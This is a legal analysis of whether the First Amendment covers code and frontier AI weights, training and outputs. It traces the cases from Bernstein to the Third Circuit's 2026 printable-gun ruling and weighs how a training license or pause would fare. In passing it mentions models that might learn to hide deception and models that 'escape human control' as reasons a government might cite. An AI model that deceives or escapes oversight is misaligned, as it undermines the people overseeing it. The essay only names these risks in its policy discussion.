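Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley. Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function, which reduces a file to a short digital fingerprint, into an encryption system. The export rules did not restrict hash functions, so publishing Snuffle would also have exposed a weakness in the rules. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (Northern District of California, April 1996), Judge Marilyn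 Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, and saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. That December she held that the State Department's license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version.

The Ninth Circuit agreed with her, 2–1, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely, test them and let colleagues check them, so it treated encryption source code "as employed by those in the field of cryptography" as expression. It offered no opinion on object code, because the record did not show anyone using it expressively. It struck down the license requirement because it gave officials too much discretion and too few procedural duties. Judge Thomas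 Nelson dissented, comparing source code to a tool for building an encryption machine. He thought its ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages, even though academics might share it to show what they had built.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the 1999 opinion within months so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000. The opinion binds no court, though lawyers still cite it for its reasoning.

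Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a license to export the chapter electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. The court compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It did not ask how Junger's readers would use his programs. Because the code could also encrypt messages, the court chose intermediate scrutiny as the test for regulating it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

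The Second Circuit did apply that test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios had encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS to prevent copying. Eric Corley posted DeCSS, a program others had written to remove the encryption, on the website of *2600*, his magazine for hackers. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law that bans distributing tools for defeating copy protection. Corley had posted both source code and object code, and the court held that the First Amendment covered both because programmers could learn from either. It still upheld an order forbidding him to post the program or link to it. The law applied to DeCSS because of its "capacity to instruct a computer to decrypt CSS," which the court did not regard as speech.

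Only in *Junger* did a court come close to saying that the First Amendment covers all source code, and it did not address object code. Coverage also rarely led to victory. Karn and Corley lost, Junger won only a chance to continue his case, and the one appellate decision that struck down a restriction no longer has legal force. The popular summary is therefore wrong about both coverage and outcomes. Programmers gained more from the Commerce Department, which in 2000 began letting people post most publicly available encryption source code if they notified the government.

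### The 3D-printed gun files

The next major dispute began under the same kind of export rule. Defense Distributed, a Texas organization that Cody Wilson founded in 2012, publishes computer files for making guns and gun parts. In May 2013 it released plans for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make at home, without a serial number. Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down. Von Sohsten recounts in *Is Code Protected Speech?* that the department classified the files as technical data about weapons and treated posting them online as an export that required its approval.

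Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and sought a preliminary injunction. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit refused it without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would limit the company's freedom only temporarily, while files wrongly released could never be recalled. The same reasoning would apply easily to a developer that wanted to publish model weights. Judge Edith Jones, who also wrote the Fifth Circuit's 2026 home-distilling opinion, dissented. She argued that the government could not block the publication of lawful, unclassified information merely by invoking national security, and that the State Department had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license.

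The government settled the case in 2018, agreeing to let Defense Distributed share its files with Americans. According to von Sohsten, a State Department spokesman later confirmed that the Justice Department had recommended settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer "digital instructions" that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The ban covers design files and other code that a computer stores and displays as a digital model. Defense Distributed now screens its customers and refuses to send files to New Jersey residents without a federal firearms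 license. It challenged the law with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members want to receive the files and publish their own.

### The Third Circuit's test for code

In the district court, the plaintiffs argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. The judge disagreed, found that their complaint did not explain what the files expressed, and invited them to add the missing facts. They appealed instead. In February 2026, all three judges on the Third Circuit panel voted to affirm the dismissal.

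Krause accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but wrote that "coverage cannot be assumed because code is inherently functional." A challenger must show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment. She compared writing such code to building a car engine, which a mechanic adjusts until it runs.

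She also rejected *Junger*'s musical analogy. She reasoned that composing and performing music are always expressive, and that a written score, unlike written code, cannot by itself carry out a task that expresses nothing. She also found that an act is not protected merely because it could teach somebody something. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she observed that robbing a bank is an instructive way to show how to rob one, but no one has a constitutional right to do it. She added that laws against spreading ransomware do not automatically violate the Constitution, and that companies whose products run on defective code can still face lawsuits for the damage.

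The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information and that information is speech. They relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (Supreme Court, 2011), which struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions. The majority wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. Krause treated the remark as a side comment, because the Court had ruled against Vermont for trying to suppress marketing messages that conflicted with the state's goals. She read *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (Supreme Court, 2001) similarly. That decision protected the disclosure of a recorded phone call, but the call was about a teachers' union's contract negotiations, and the person who passed on the tape wanted others to know what the speakers had said.

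She found a closer comparison in aeronautical charts. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Ninth Circuit, 1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court refused to hold the publisher liable and contrasted the book's ideas with a pilot's chart, which it likened to a compass. One weakness of the comparison with code is that the chart cases concerned whether a company should pay for its errors, not whether the government could stop people from publishing accurate charts.

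The panel then listed five considerations for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code. The examples in this table are illustrative, and several come from the older cases.

| Consideration | Favors coverage | Weighs against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Source code that programmers can read | Object code meant only for a processor |
| Use in context | Colleagues study the code and test its logic | A user clicks once and the program runs |
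| Who communicates with whom | One programmer addresses another | A person sends commands to a machine |
| Purpose | To explain a method | To make a device perform a task |
| What the code communicates | An idea about encryption | Nothing beyond the machine's instructions |

The opinion does not rank these considerations or specify how many a challenger must satisfy. The same file can also be both expressive and functional, as when a cryptographer's source code explains a method to colleagues and encrypts messages for other people. Model weights are harder to classify because they are neither source code nor object code in the usual sense.

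The panel never applied the test to the gun files because the complaint lacked necessary details. The panel could not tell which files the law prohibited. New Jersey does not ban text files about firearms statutes, for example, and "files concerning" the Liberator might have contained only the pistol's history. The plaintiffs also did not explain how people used the technical files or what ideas they conveyed. They asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but under federal procedural rules judges disregard conclusions that lack supporting facts. The plaintiffs had already declined to amend the complaint, so the dismissal was final.

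They also lost their other constitutional claims. The panel found no standing for the Second Amendment claim because the complaint did not identify anyone the law had stopped from printing a gun. It rejected the argument that "may be used" was too vague because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a factual question that a jury can decide, even in a difficult case.

Both sides of the gun debate have overstated the decision. The panel found only that these plaintiffs had not shown a constitutional barrier, but Everytown, a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in the case, titled its account *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (Everytown Law). The panel also said that expressive use is what can bring code within the First Amendment, yet Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code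 Is Speech' Case*, wrote for a gun-rights outlet that the court had denied protection to "pure code" even when people could put it to expressive ends. Wilson told Courthouse News that his side had described what it did and that the ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question." He has a point about the evasion, since eight years of litigation have not settled whether the files are speech, but the plaintiffs passed up a chance to supply the facts that might have forced an answer.

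### Whether function matters before or after coverage

The full Third Circuit refused the plaintiffs' request to rehear the case on April 10. On August 10 their lawyers, Flores and Blackman (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to take it as No. 26-184. They raise two questions, one of which comes from a long dispute over where the case belongs. A Texas judge sent it to New Jersey, the Fifth Circuit ruled that he should not have, and the New Jersey court refused three times to send it back. The other question is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more," or only code that shows further signs of expression.

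According to Flores and Blackman, the Third and Sixth Circuits disagree about when a court should consider what code does. Under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger*, the First Amendment covers source code that communicates ideas, and the court considers the code's function later, when it asks whether the government has a good enough reason for the restriction. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the code's function can keep the First Amendment from covering it at all.

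To see why the order matters, suppose a state bans distributing software that unlocks other people's cars. A company sells a ready-made unlocking app, and a security researcher publishes source code to prove that a manufacturer's locks are weak.

Courts in the Sixth Circuit would immediately treat the researcher's source code as speech covered by the First Amendment. The state would then have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. Preventing car theft is clearly important, but the state might struggle to justify applying the ban to published research. The company might also argue that its app is covered, though the court in *Junger* did not decide how to treat object code. Even if the app were covered, the company would probably lose, as Corley did.

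In the Third Circuit, the company would probably lose at the first stage. Its app has no evident purpose except unlocking cars, so the state would need only a rational basis for the ban. The researcher could still get First Amendment coverage by describing the code's readers, its purpose and the flaw it revealed. The main difference for the researcher is having to put detailed facts about expression into the complaint before obtaining any documents or testimony from the state. A mistake there can end the case before the state has to justify the ban.

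Coverage also gives challengers legal arguments they would otherwise lack. The rules on prior restraint, including the procedural safeguards that courts demand of permit systems, protect only covered speech, and the easier standard for facial challenges applies only to laws that restrict such speech. In a dispute over a release license, these arguments could matter more than the choice between two levels of scrutiny, because a court might strike down the license requirement for lacking a deadline for the government's decision, even if the government had an excellent reason to require a license. The district court in New Jersey did not reach either issue after finding the complaint inadequate.

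The argument for considering function first is strongest for ordinary products. Cars, medical devices and power plants run on software. If the First Amendment covered every program, any manufacturer could demand heightened scrutiny of a safety rule by pointing out that engineers can read its code. A supporter of *Junger* could reply that intermediate scrutiny would still let the government ban ransomware and require safe brakes. But the government would have to defend many routine rules in court, and a rule that referred to what software communicates might trigger strict scrutiny.

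Flores and Blackman reply that they see no reason to treat code differently from speech that causes harm. Inciting a riot and threatening to kill someone both have practical effects, yet courts still treat the words as speech and ask when the government may punish them. The lawyers also point out that the Supreme Court has refused to exclude unfamiliar media such as films, the internet and video games from the First Amendment. They warn that the Third Circuit's test requires something close to expert testimony in a complaint, which is especially hard to provide when a technology is new.

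The analogy works better for some code than for other code. A speaker who incites a riot has to persuade people, but a program can act as soon as someone runs it. The Second Circuit drew a similar line in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which concerned a program that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures. The sellers advised customers to follow the signals automatically, and the court held that the First Amendment did not cover a system designed to bypass the user's judgment. The gun files are less automatic. According to the complaint, they "do not self-execute," and making a gun from them requires additional software, equipment, materials and human decisions. That is a serious argument for First Amendment coverage, although the complaint also described some files as ready to insert into a 3D printer.

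The extent of the courts' disagreement depends partly on how one reads *Corley*. Krause emphasizes that the Second Circuit sorted code by its audience and said that commands to a computer are never protected. Flores and Blackman emphasize that the court granted DeCSS First Amendment coverage and considered its function later. Both descriptions are accurate, so *Corley* gives each side some support. The lawyers also cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), which described writing code as protected speech and said that every appeals court to consider the question agreed. But the government had conceded coverage, so the court did not have to decide the point, and it refused to block the copyright law at issue.

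The panel's decision conflicts with *Junger*, since the panel named the Sixth Circuit's rule and rejected it. But the New Jersey case may be poorly suited to resolving the conflict. The question in the petition is about "communicative" code, and the Third Circuit said it could not tell whether the files communicated anything. If the justices agreed that the plaintiffs had left out basic facts, they could affirm without saying much about code. They might also prefer to see how other courts use the new test. A federal district court already adopted its five considerations within about two weeks, in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* (Middle District of Florida, 2026), and denied temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts.

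The justices have shown some interest. New Jersey told them on September 18 that it would not respond to the petition, and six days later the Court asked it to. Edwards notes that a single justice can prompt such a request, so it does not mean that the petition has the four votes needed for the Court to hear the case. New Jersey got an extension and filed its brief opposing review on November 25, according to the docket page for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (Supreme Court, 2026). As of early December, the Court had not announced a decision on the petition.

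If the Court declines the case, the answer will depend on where a developer sues. The Third Circuit's test binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while *Junger* binds those in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Most leading AI developers are headquartered in California, where *Bernstein* is not binding because the opinion was withdrawn. A developer challenging an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to sue in Washington, D.C. It could cite the favorable language in *Green* there, but the government could answer that no one in that case had disputed First Amendment coverage.

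## Whether model weights, training and outputs count as speech

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights, training or outputs. The older code cases were about programs that people had written. No one writes a frontier model's weights, and a chatbot's answers have no author in the ordinary sense, so those cases settle little about frontier AI. Weights, training and outputs also raise different questions from one another. A ban on publishing weights would still let people use a chatbot on a company's servers, and a pause on training would not affect existing models.

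### Weights

In early 2024, a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on models whose weights are widely available. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and other groups warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment, and cited the court cases on source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) replied that those cases support the opposite conclusion. Cryptographers read the source code at issue in *Bernstein*, but people share weights so that a computer can run the model on new inputs.

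Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, compared a toy model's source code with its weights to show how they differ. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code. The weights are a list of numbers, and even an expert cannot tell what they mean without running the model or analyzing it with other software. He also borrowed an example from Orin Kerr, whose work the Third Circuit later used. Giving someone a new padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

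Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a limit on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. He expects this to matter little because most people use models on company servers, but that is less convincing for people who want to keep their prompts private or modify a model in ways its developer forbids. Second, the First Amendment would cover someone who publishes weights to protest AI regulation, though the restriction could still survive intermediate scrutiny.

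He goes too far in writing that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, since the Second Circuit gave it First Amendment coverage in *Corley*. His point about readability also depends on the tools available. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) observed that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. As those methods improve, researchers will learn more from weights directly. But most people would still copy the file to run it, so that part of the argument will hold up better.

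Paradis (2024), a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He divides an AI system into algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, and weights, which are data. He would let the government regulate most algorithms under intermediate scrutiny, as courts have done with instructions for making drugs or evading taxes. But he considers a language model's weights "pure speech" because they encode a large body of human writing that people selected. He therefore argues that laws aimed at a language model's creation, size or distribution should face strict scrutiny.

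He does not think it matters that people cannot read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable either, and the First Amendment protects music that has no literal meaning. He also argues that weights carry a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's, because their developers made different editorial choices.

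The comparison with a compact disc has a weakness, which Paradis partly concedes. A player reproduces the song the band recorded, while a language model produces new text for each prompt, including answers that contradict each other. Paradis replies that no existing rule makes this difference decisive, but no existing decision treats a file of model weights as pure speech either. His editorial argument also fits some kinds of training better than others. When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model at mathematics, a program may simply check whether each answer is correct, so the weights change a great deal without anyone selecting a viewpoint.

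Mark and Scher also distinguish algorithms from weights but reach the opposite conclusion. They think the First Amendment likely covers the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write them as text, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. They compare AI development to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers even though the foundation and elevator shafts are functional. They consider weights closer to the functional parts because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They also think a company's proprietary algorithms may get less protection than an academic's, and they describe the law on software as unsettled.

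Mark and Scher have the better reading of the older cases, which depended on what people could learn from code. Their position would let the government restrict a file of weights more easily than the paper or source code that explains how to produce it. But it does not rule out that researchers could use some weights to communicate a finding.

### Two laboratories under the Third Circuit's test

The Third Circuit acknowledged in the printable-gun case that some technical files may not fit neatly into source code or object code. Its five considerations for deciding whether the First Amendment covers code could therefore be applied to model weights.

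Suppose a laboratory wants to publish an open-weight model and a paper on a training method that makes models less likely to deceive users, but a new law requires a license to release the weights. The First Amendment plainly covers the paper. The weights look more like object code than source code, and most people who download them will simply run the model, which weakens the laboratory's claim that the weights are speech. But the weights can also convey scientific evidence to other researchers, who may study them to see whether the method changed how the model represents false statements or only taught it to hide them.

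The laboratory's hardest task would be to explain what the weights communicate. If they show only how this particular model works, they resemble the padlock. The laboratory would have a better case for coverage if they conveyed a finding about how training changes neural networks in general. Its complaint should identify the researchers who will study the file, the tools they will use and the claim they will test, to avoid the gun plaintiffs' mistake. With those facts, the complaint would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. A ruling for the laboratory might protect only that scientific use, in which case companies that just want to run the model would still need a license.

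Suppose another laboratory keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. It loads the weights onto chips to run the model, and customers never receive them. The laboratory is not communicating through the weights, so an order to keep the file inside the building, or to stop loading it onto the chips, would not prevent such communication. Nor would the order stop staff from discussing what they find when they study the weights. To bring a speech claim, the laboratory would have to rely on its choices in training or on the answers its customers read.

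The laboratory that publishes its weights would therefore have the stronger claim under this test, even though the government could never reverse the release. Irreversibility might help the government justify a license, but it is not one of the factors the court considers when deciding whether something counts as speech.

### Training as conduct or as the making of speech

If courts see a training run only as an industrial process, a training license needs little justification. Salib and colleagues compare AI safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires during a dry year in a state prone to wildfires. The ban is constitutional, even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

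Developers would respond that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by regulating the production of speech instead of the speech itself. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, the Supreme Court wrote that it makes no difference whether a law regulates creating, distributing or consuming speech. The Seventh Circuit applied similar reasoning in *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), holding that the right to publish a recording includes a right to make it. These cases support the developers' argument only if a training run produces speech. They also concerned laws aimed specifically at games or recordings, while a compute threshold applies based on the amount of computation.

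The developer could then turn to the remark in *Sorrell* that creating and sharing information is speech. Weights are information in a broad sense, and training creates them. But the Court said that Vermont would lose even if the prescription records were a mere commodity, because the state had kept them from drug marketers while letting others use them. The Court compared Vermont's law to one that barred trade magazines from buying ink. *Sorrell* therefore helps a developer if the government cuts off data or computing power because it dislikes what a model will output, but it helps much less against a limit that applies regardless of what the model is for.

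In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publications used. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court ruled against the tax because it singled out the press, and then a few large publishers within the press, but did not find that the legislature had meant to punish anyone. A special burden on the materials of speech can therefore violate the First Amendment even if those materials, like ink, express nothing themselves.

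The government's best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (Supreme Court, 1986). After an undercover investigation found prostitution inside an adult bookstore near Buffalo, New York, the authorities sought to close the building for a year. The store argued that this would stop it from selling books. The Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because the closure had nothing to do with the books and the owners could sell them elsewhere. It said that courts should examine such a rule for its effect on speech only when expressive conduct led to the penalty, or when a rule on nonexpressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as the ink tax did.

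Under *Arcara*, much depends on how a training rule is designed. A license that barred developers from training on published virology papers would restrict the use of particular information, so it would look more like *Sorrell*. A limit on electricity use that covered every data center would look like the bookstore closure in *Arcara*. A compute threshold is closer to the electricity limit because it does not mention data or subject matter, but it would affect far fewer companies than the electricity limit would.

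### Training a model on stated values

Developers have a stronger claim when they try to give a model a particular character. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude using a published document that describes the values it wants Claude to have. A developer could argue from *303 Creative v. Elenis* (Supreme Court, 2023) that such training is expression. Lorie Smith, a Colorado website designer, feared that the state's antidiscrimination law would force her to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. The Court held, 6–3, that Colorado could not make her create websites with a message she rejected. On this argument, a developer that writes down its values, chooses examples that reflect them and rewards the model for following them expresses a view, much as Smith would through a website.

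The comparison has limits. Colorado had agreed with Smith that her websites would be expressive, so the Court did not have to decide that question. She would also have approved the words on each site, while a developer cannot foresee most of what its model will write. Because Smith objected to being forced to convey a message, the argument would work best against a license condition that told developers which values to teach their models. It would be weaker against a pause, which would stop developers from making new models but would not require them to endorse anything.

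xAI, the developer of the Grok models and a SpaceX subsidiary, tried a version of this argument in April 2026. It sued over a Colorado law, passed in 2024, that required AI developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleged that Colorado was forcing the company to replace Grok's answers with the state's own views. It relied on *303 Creative* and *Moody*, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side.

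xAI's complaint describes training as a series of value judgments. Developers choose which sources to include, write example answers to difficult questions, and instruct human reviewers on how to rank responses. The complaint gives the example of a hypothetical developer from Oklahoma City who trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, a player on the local team, as the best player in basketball, when its original data favored Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets. The example is simplified, since a real model does not store such a preference in a single number, but developers can change a model's answers to such questions through training.

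xAI's complaint is less helpful to a developer challenging a limit on computing power. Developers use judgment when they choose text for the initial training, but most of xAI's examples of editorial choice come from later stages, such as writing ideal answers and ranking responses. A cap on total operations would not dictate the developer's choices at any of these stages.

The court never had to decide whether xAI was right. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung protected alleged violations from penalties until at least 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Both sides had asked for a delay because legislators might change the law. Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement on May 14, as Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump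 Administration* reports. The new law drops many of the provisions that xAI challenged and may make some or all of its claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Polis and the state's attorney general had wanted changes since 2024, so the replacement is little evidence of how strong xAI's speech argument was.

### The claimed right to do research

Some developers and universities might defend training as scientific research. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. Their discussion mainly concerns government secrecy rules that would stop researchers from publishing. A right to publish findings does not necessarily include a right to run the experiment. A chemist, for example, may publish a theory about nerve agents without having a right to make them.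 In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a citizen wanted to visit Cuba to learn about conditions there. The Supreme Court upheld limits on travel to the country and said that the right to speak does not include an unrestrained right to gather information.

Researchers could reply that machine learning depends heavily on experiments. Developers often cannot tell whether a training method will work at large scale without trying it, so a ban on large runs can suppress a discovery as effectively as a ban on publishing it. This argument would be strongest if the government wanted to stop people from learning something. A ban on all research into AI systems that improve themselves would single out a subject, so a court could reasonably suspect censorship. A uniform cap on the number of operations in a training run would give less reason for suspicion, and scientists could still publish theories, source code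 and results from smaller models.

### Outputs

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment should protect a model's outputs. They based this on the rights of users, who want to read what the model writes and may use it to produce their own speech, and to a lesser extent on the rights of the company that creates it, rather than on any rights of the program itself.

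In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) develops the argument about readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, without deciding whether the foreign publisher had any. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it ruled that a state could not hold a bookseller strictly liable for stocking an obscene book, because cautious sellers would then offer fewer lawful books. Barthold reasons that vague duties on AI companies would similarly reduce what their users can read.

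The user's right to speak is easier to see. If a candidate asks a model to draft a speech, then edits and delivers it, the speech is the candidate's. Mark and Scher would protect such uses because the model amplifies a person's message, even if its output is not exactly what the person had in mind. They doubt that courts will recognize a model as a speaker in its own right.

Barthold bases his argument for the developer's rights on *Moody*, the 2024 decision on state social media laws. In guidance for the lower courts, a majority explained that a company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to remove, label or rank in a feed. Barthold argues that a developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and decides what a model should refuse to do. He cites the public anger at Google in 2024 after its image generator produced racially diverse Vikings and Nazis. People blamed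 Google because they believed it controlled what the model expressed.

*Moody* does not go quite that far. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards of the company's own. A chatbot responds closely to each user but also follows its developer's rules, so it falls between those feeds and the ones the Court discussed. A developer makes a recognizable editorial choice when it forbids its model to praise terrorism, but such a choice is harder to find in the model's explanation of how to repair a bicycle.

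Salib and colleagues think this lack of a human message is typical. Developers build frontier models to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither the developer nor the user knows or believes. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, although OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about them. It can also call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. Salib and colleagues conclude that such outputs do not usually communicate one person's ideas to another. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that if a model's output is not speech, users generally have at most a weak First Amendment right to receive it. They would protect outputs when a developer directs the model toward a particular message, but not merely because the developer has added a minor filter.

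The argument about readers shows the main weakness in that position. A person can learn from a model's account of a war, or change her mind about a tax after reading its analysis, even if no human wrote the words. If the First Amendment did not cover such text, the government could forbid chatbots to criticize the president. Salib and colleagues agree that courts should strike down such a law. They regard general AI systems as tools for expression, which get some constitutional protection but less than speech itself. However, the cases about readers all involved material that humans had written, so *Lamont* does not prove that text without a human author deserves the same protection.

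Both sides would stop the government from suppressing political criticism in chatbot answers, but they disagree about a rule that keeps a model from giving detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. Salib and colleagues would expect a court to apply intermediate scrutiny, or something similarly deferential, to such a rule. If the model's answer counts as ordinary speech, a rule that restricts it because of its subject would normally face strict scrutiny.

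Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, where she joined the majority but also wrote separately. If a platform asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what that means, she asked, has any human being with First Amendment rights made an expressive choice? She did not answer, but her question has already influenced other judges, including Anne Conway in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Middle District of Florida, 2025). In that case, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with one of its characters. Judge Conway let the company raise its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's words were speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

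Barthold considers a requirement of human choice unworkable. He points out that Jackson Pollock did not plan where every drop of paint would land, and that no librarian knows every opinion in a large library. He also cites *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (Supreme Court, 1995), which let parade organizers exclude a group even though they had admitted most others without examining their messages. The examples show that a speaker need not control every detail. But Pollock chose to make each painting, while a developer may learn of an answer only after a user complains, if at all. Barrett's question also concerned the company's rights, so a negative answer would not settle the rights of people who read the output.

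Some outputs have no human reader, such as an AI agent's commands to transfer money, delete files or operate laboratory equipment. Salib and colleagues also mention models that design proteins. *Vartuli*, the currency-trading case, suggests that the First Amendment does not cover commands that bypass human judgment. A rule against agents breaking into computer networks would therefore be easier to defend than a rule against chatbots explaining how networks work, even if the same model could do both.

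### From outputs back to computing power

Even if the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment fully protects a chatbot's answers, a limit on training compute would not automatically be a speech restriction. Newspapers have First Amendment rights, but their printing plants must obey fire codes and pollution limits. In *Arcara*, the Court allowed the state to close a bookstore even though the books in it were protected. A compute threshold would apply to a model that forecasts the weather as well as to one that writes essays. Under a pause, people could still use existing models to read and write about any subject.

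Paradis offers the best reply, arguing that a language model's size is part of its expression, as resolution is part of an image. More computing power can let a model represent more of the world in greater detail, so a limit on training would reduce the quality of what people can read. Similarly, courts would treat a law limiting all books to 100 pages, whatever their subject, as a limit on speech. But this example supports First Amendment coverage better than it supports the strict scrutiny Paradis wants, because a page limit does not depend on what the author has to say.

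A developer could strengthen that reply with *Minneapolis Star*. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would apply mainly to language models and similar general-purpose systems, though it may sound neutral. If the law also applied only to companies with very high revenue, it might cover even fewer firms than Minnesota's ink tax did. The government would answer that Minnesota could have raised the same money through a general tax, while a limit on the largest training runs addresses a danger that smaller runs are less likely to create. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to apply strict scrutiny to a law that singled out cable companies, because their control over what reached viewers' homes justified treating them differently.

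In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court said it had no clear framework for deciding when a rule that regulates nonexpressive activity but mainly burdens speakers needs heightened scrutiny. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or see it banned in the United States needed such scrutiny, and upheld the law. A court could take the same approach to a compute limit and avoid deciding whether training is speech.

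The government's stated reasons could still weaken its case. Concurring in *Arcara*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that the First Amendment would apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a bookstore because of what it sold. The government could plausibly say that a pause regulated a dangerous activity if members of Congress defended it by citing stolen weights, cyberattacks or models that escape human control. The same pause would look much more like a restriction on speech if they said that chatbots were spreading the wrong opinions before an election.

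## How a court would judge a license or pause that restricts speech

Even if a court decides that the First Amendment covers training or releasing a model, the government can still win. The court would first ask whether the rule targets content and then whether it is a prior restraint. A license requirement also has to limit officials' discretion and how long they can take to decide.

### Compute, capability and viewpoint

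A compute threshold applies regardless of what the model outputs, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny rather than the strict scrutiny that Paradis favors. Salib also supports a less stringent test in a law review article on AI outputs, comparing rules on those outputs to rules on loudspeakers.

A trigger based on dangerous capabilities is harder to classify. Suppose a law requires a release license for any model that can usefully help a novice make a nerve agent. Salib and colleagues argue that such a rule restricts weights "because of what they do" and not because of what they express. But a chatbot helps the novice by writing instructions, and an official must judge what those instructions convey to apply the rule.

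The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to a foreign terrorist organization. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law and petition the United Nations peacefully. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and asked for intermediate scrutiny. The Court applied a more demanding test because whether the plaintiffs would break the law depended on what they said. The law covered lessons in a specific skill but not general remarks.

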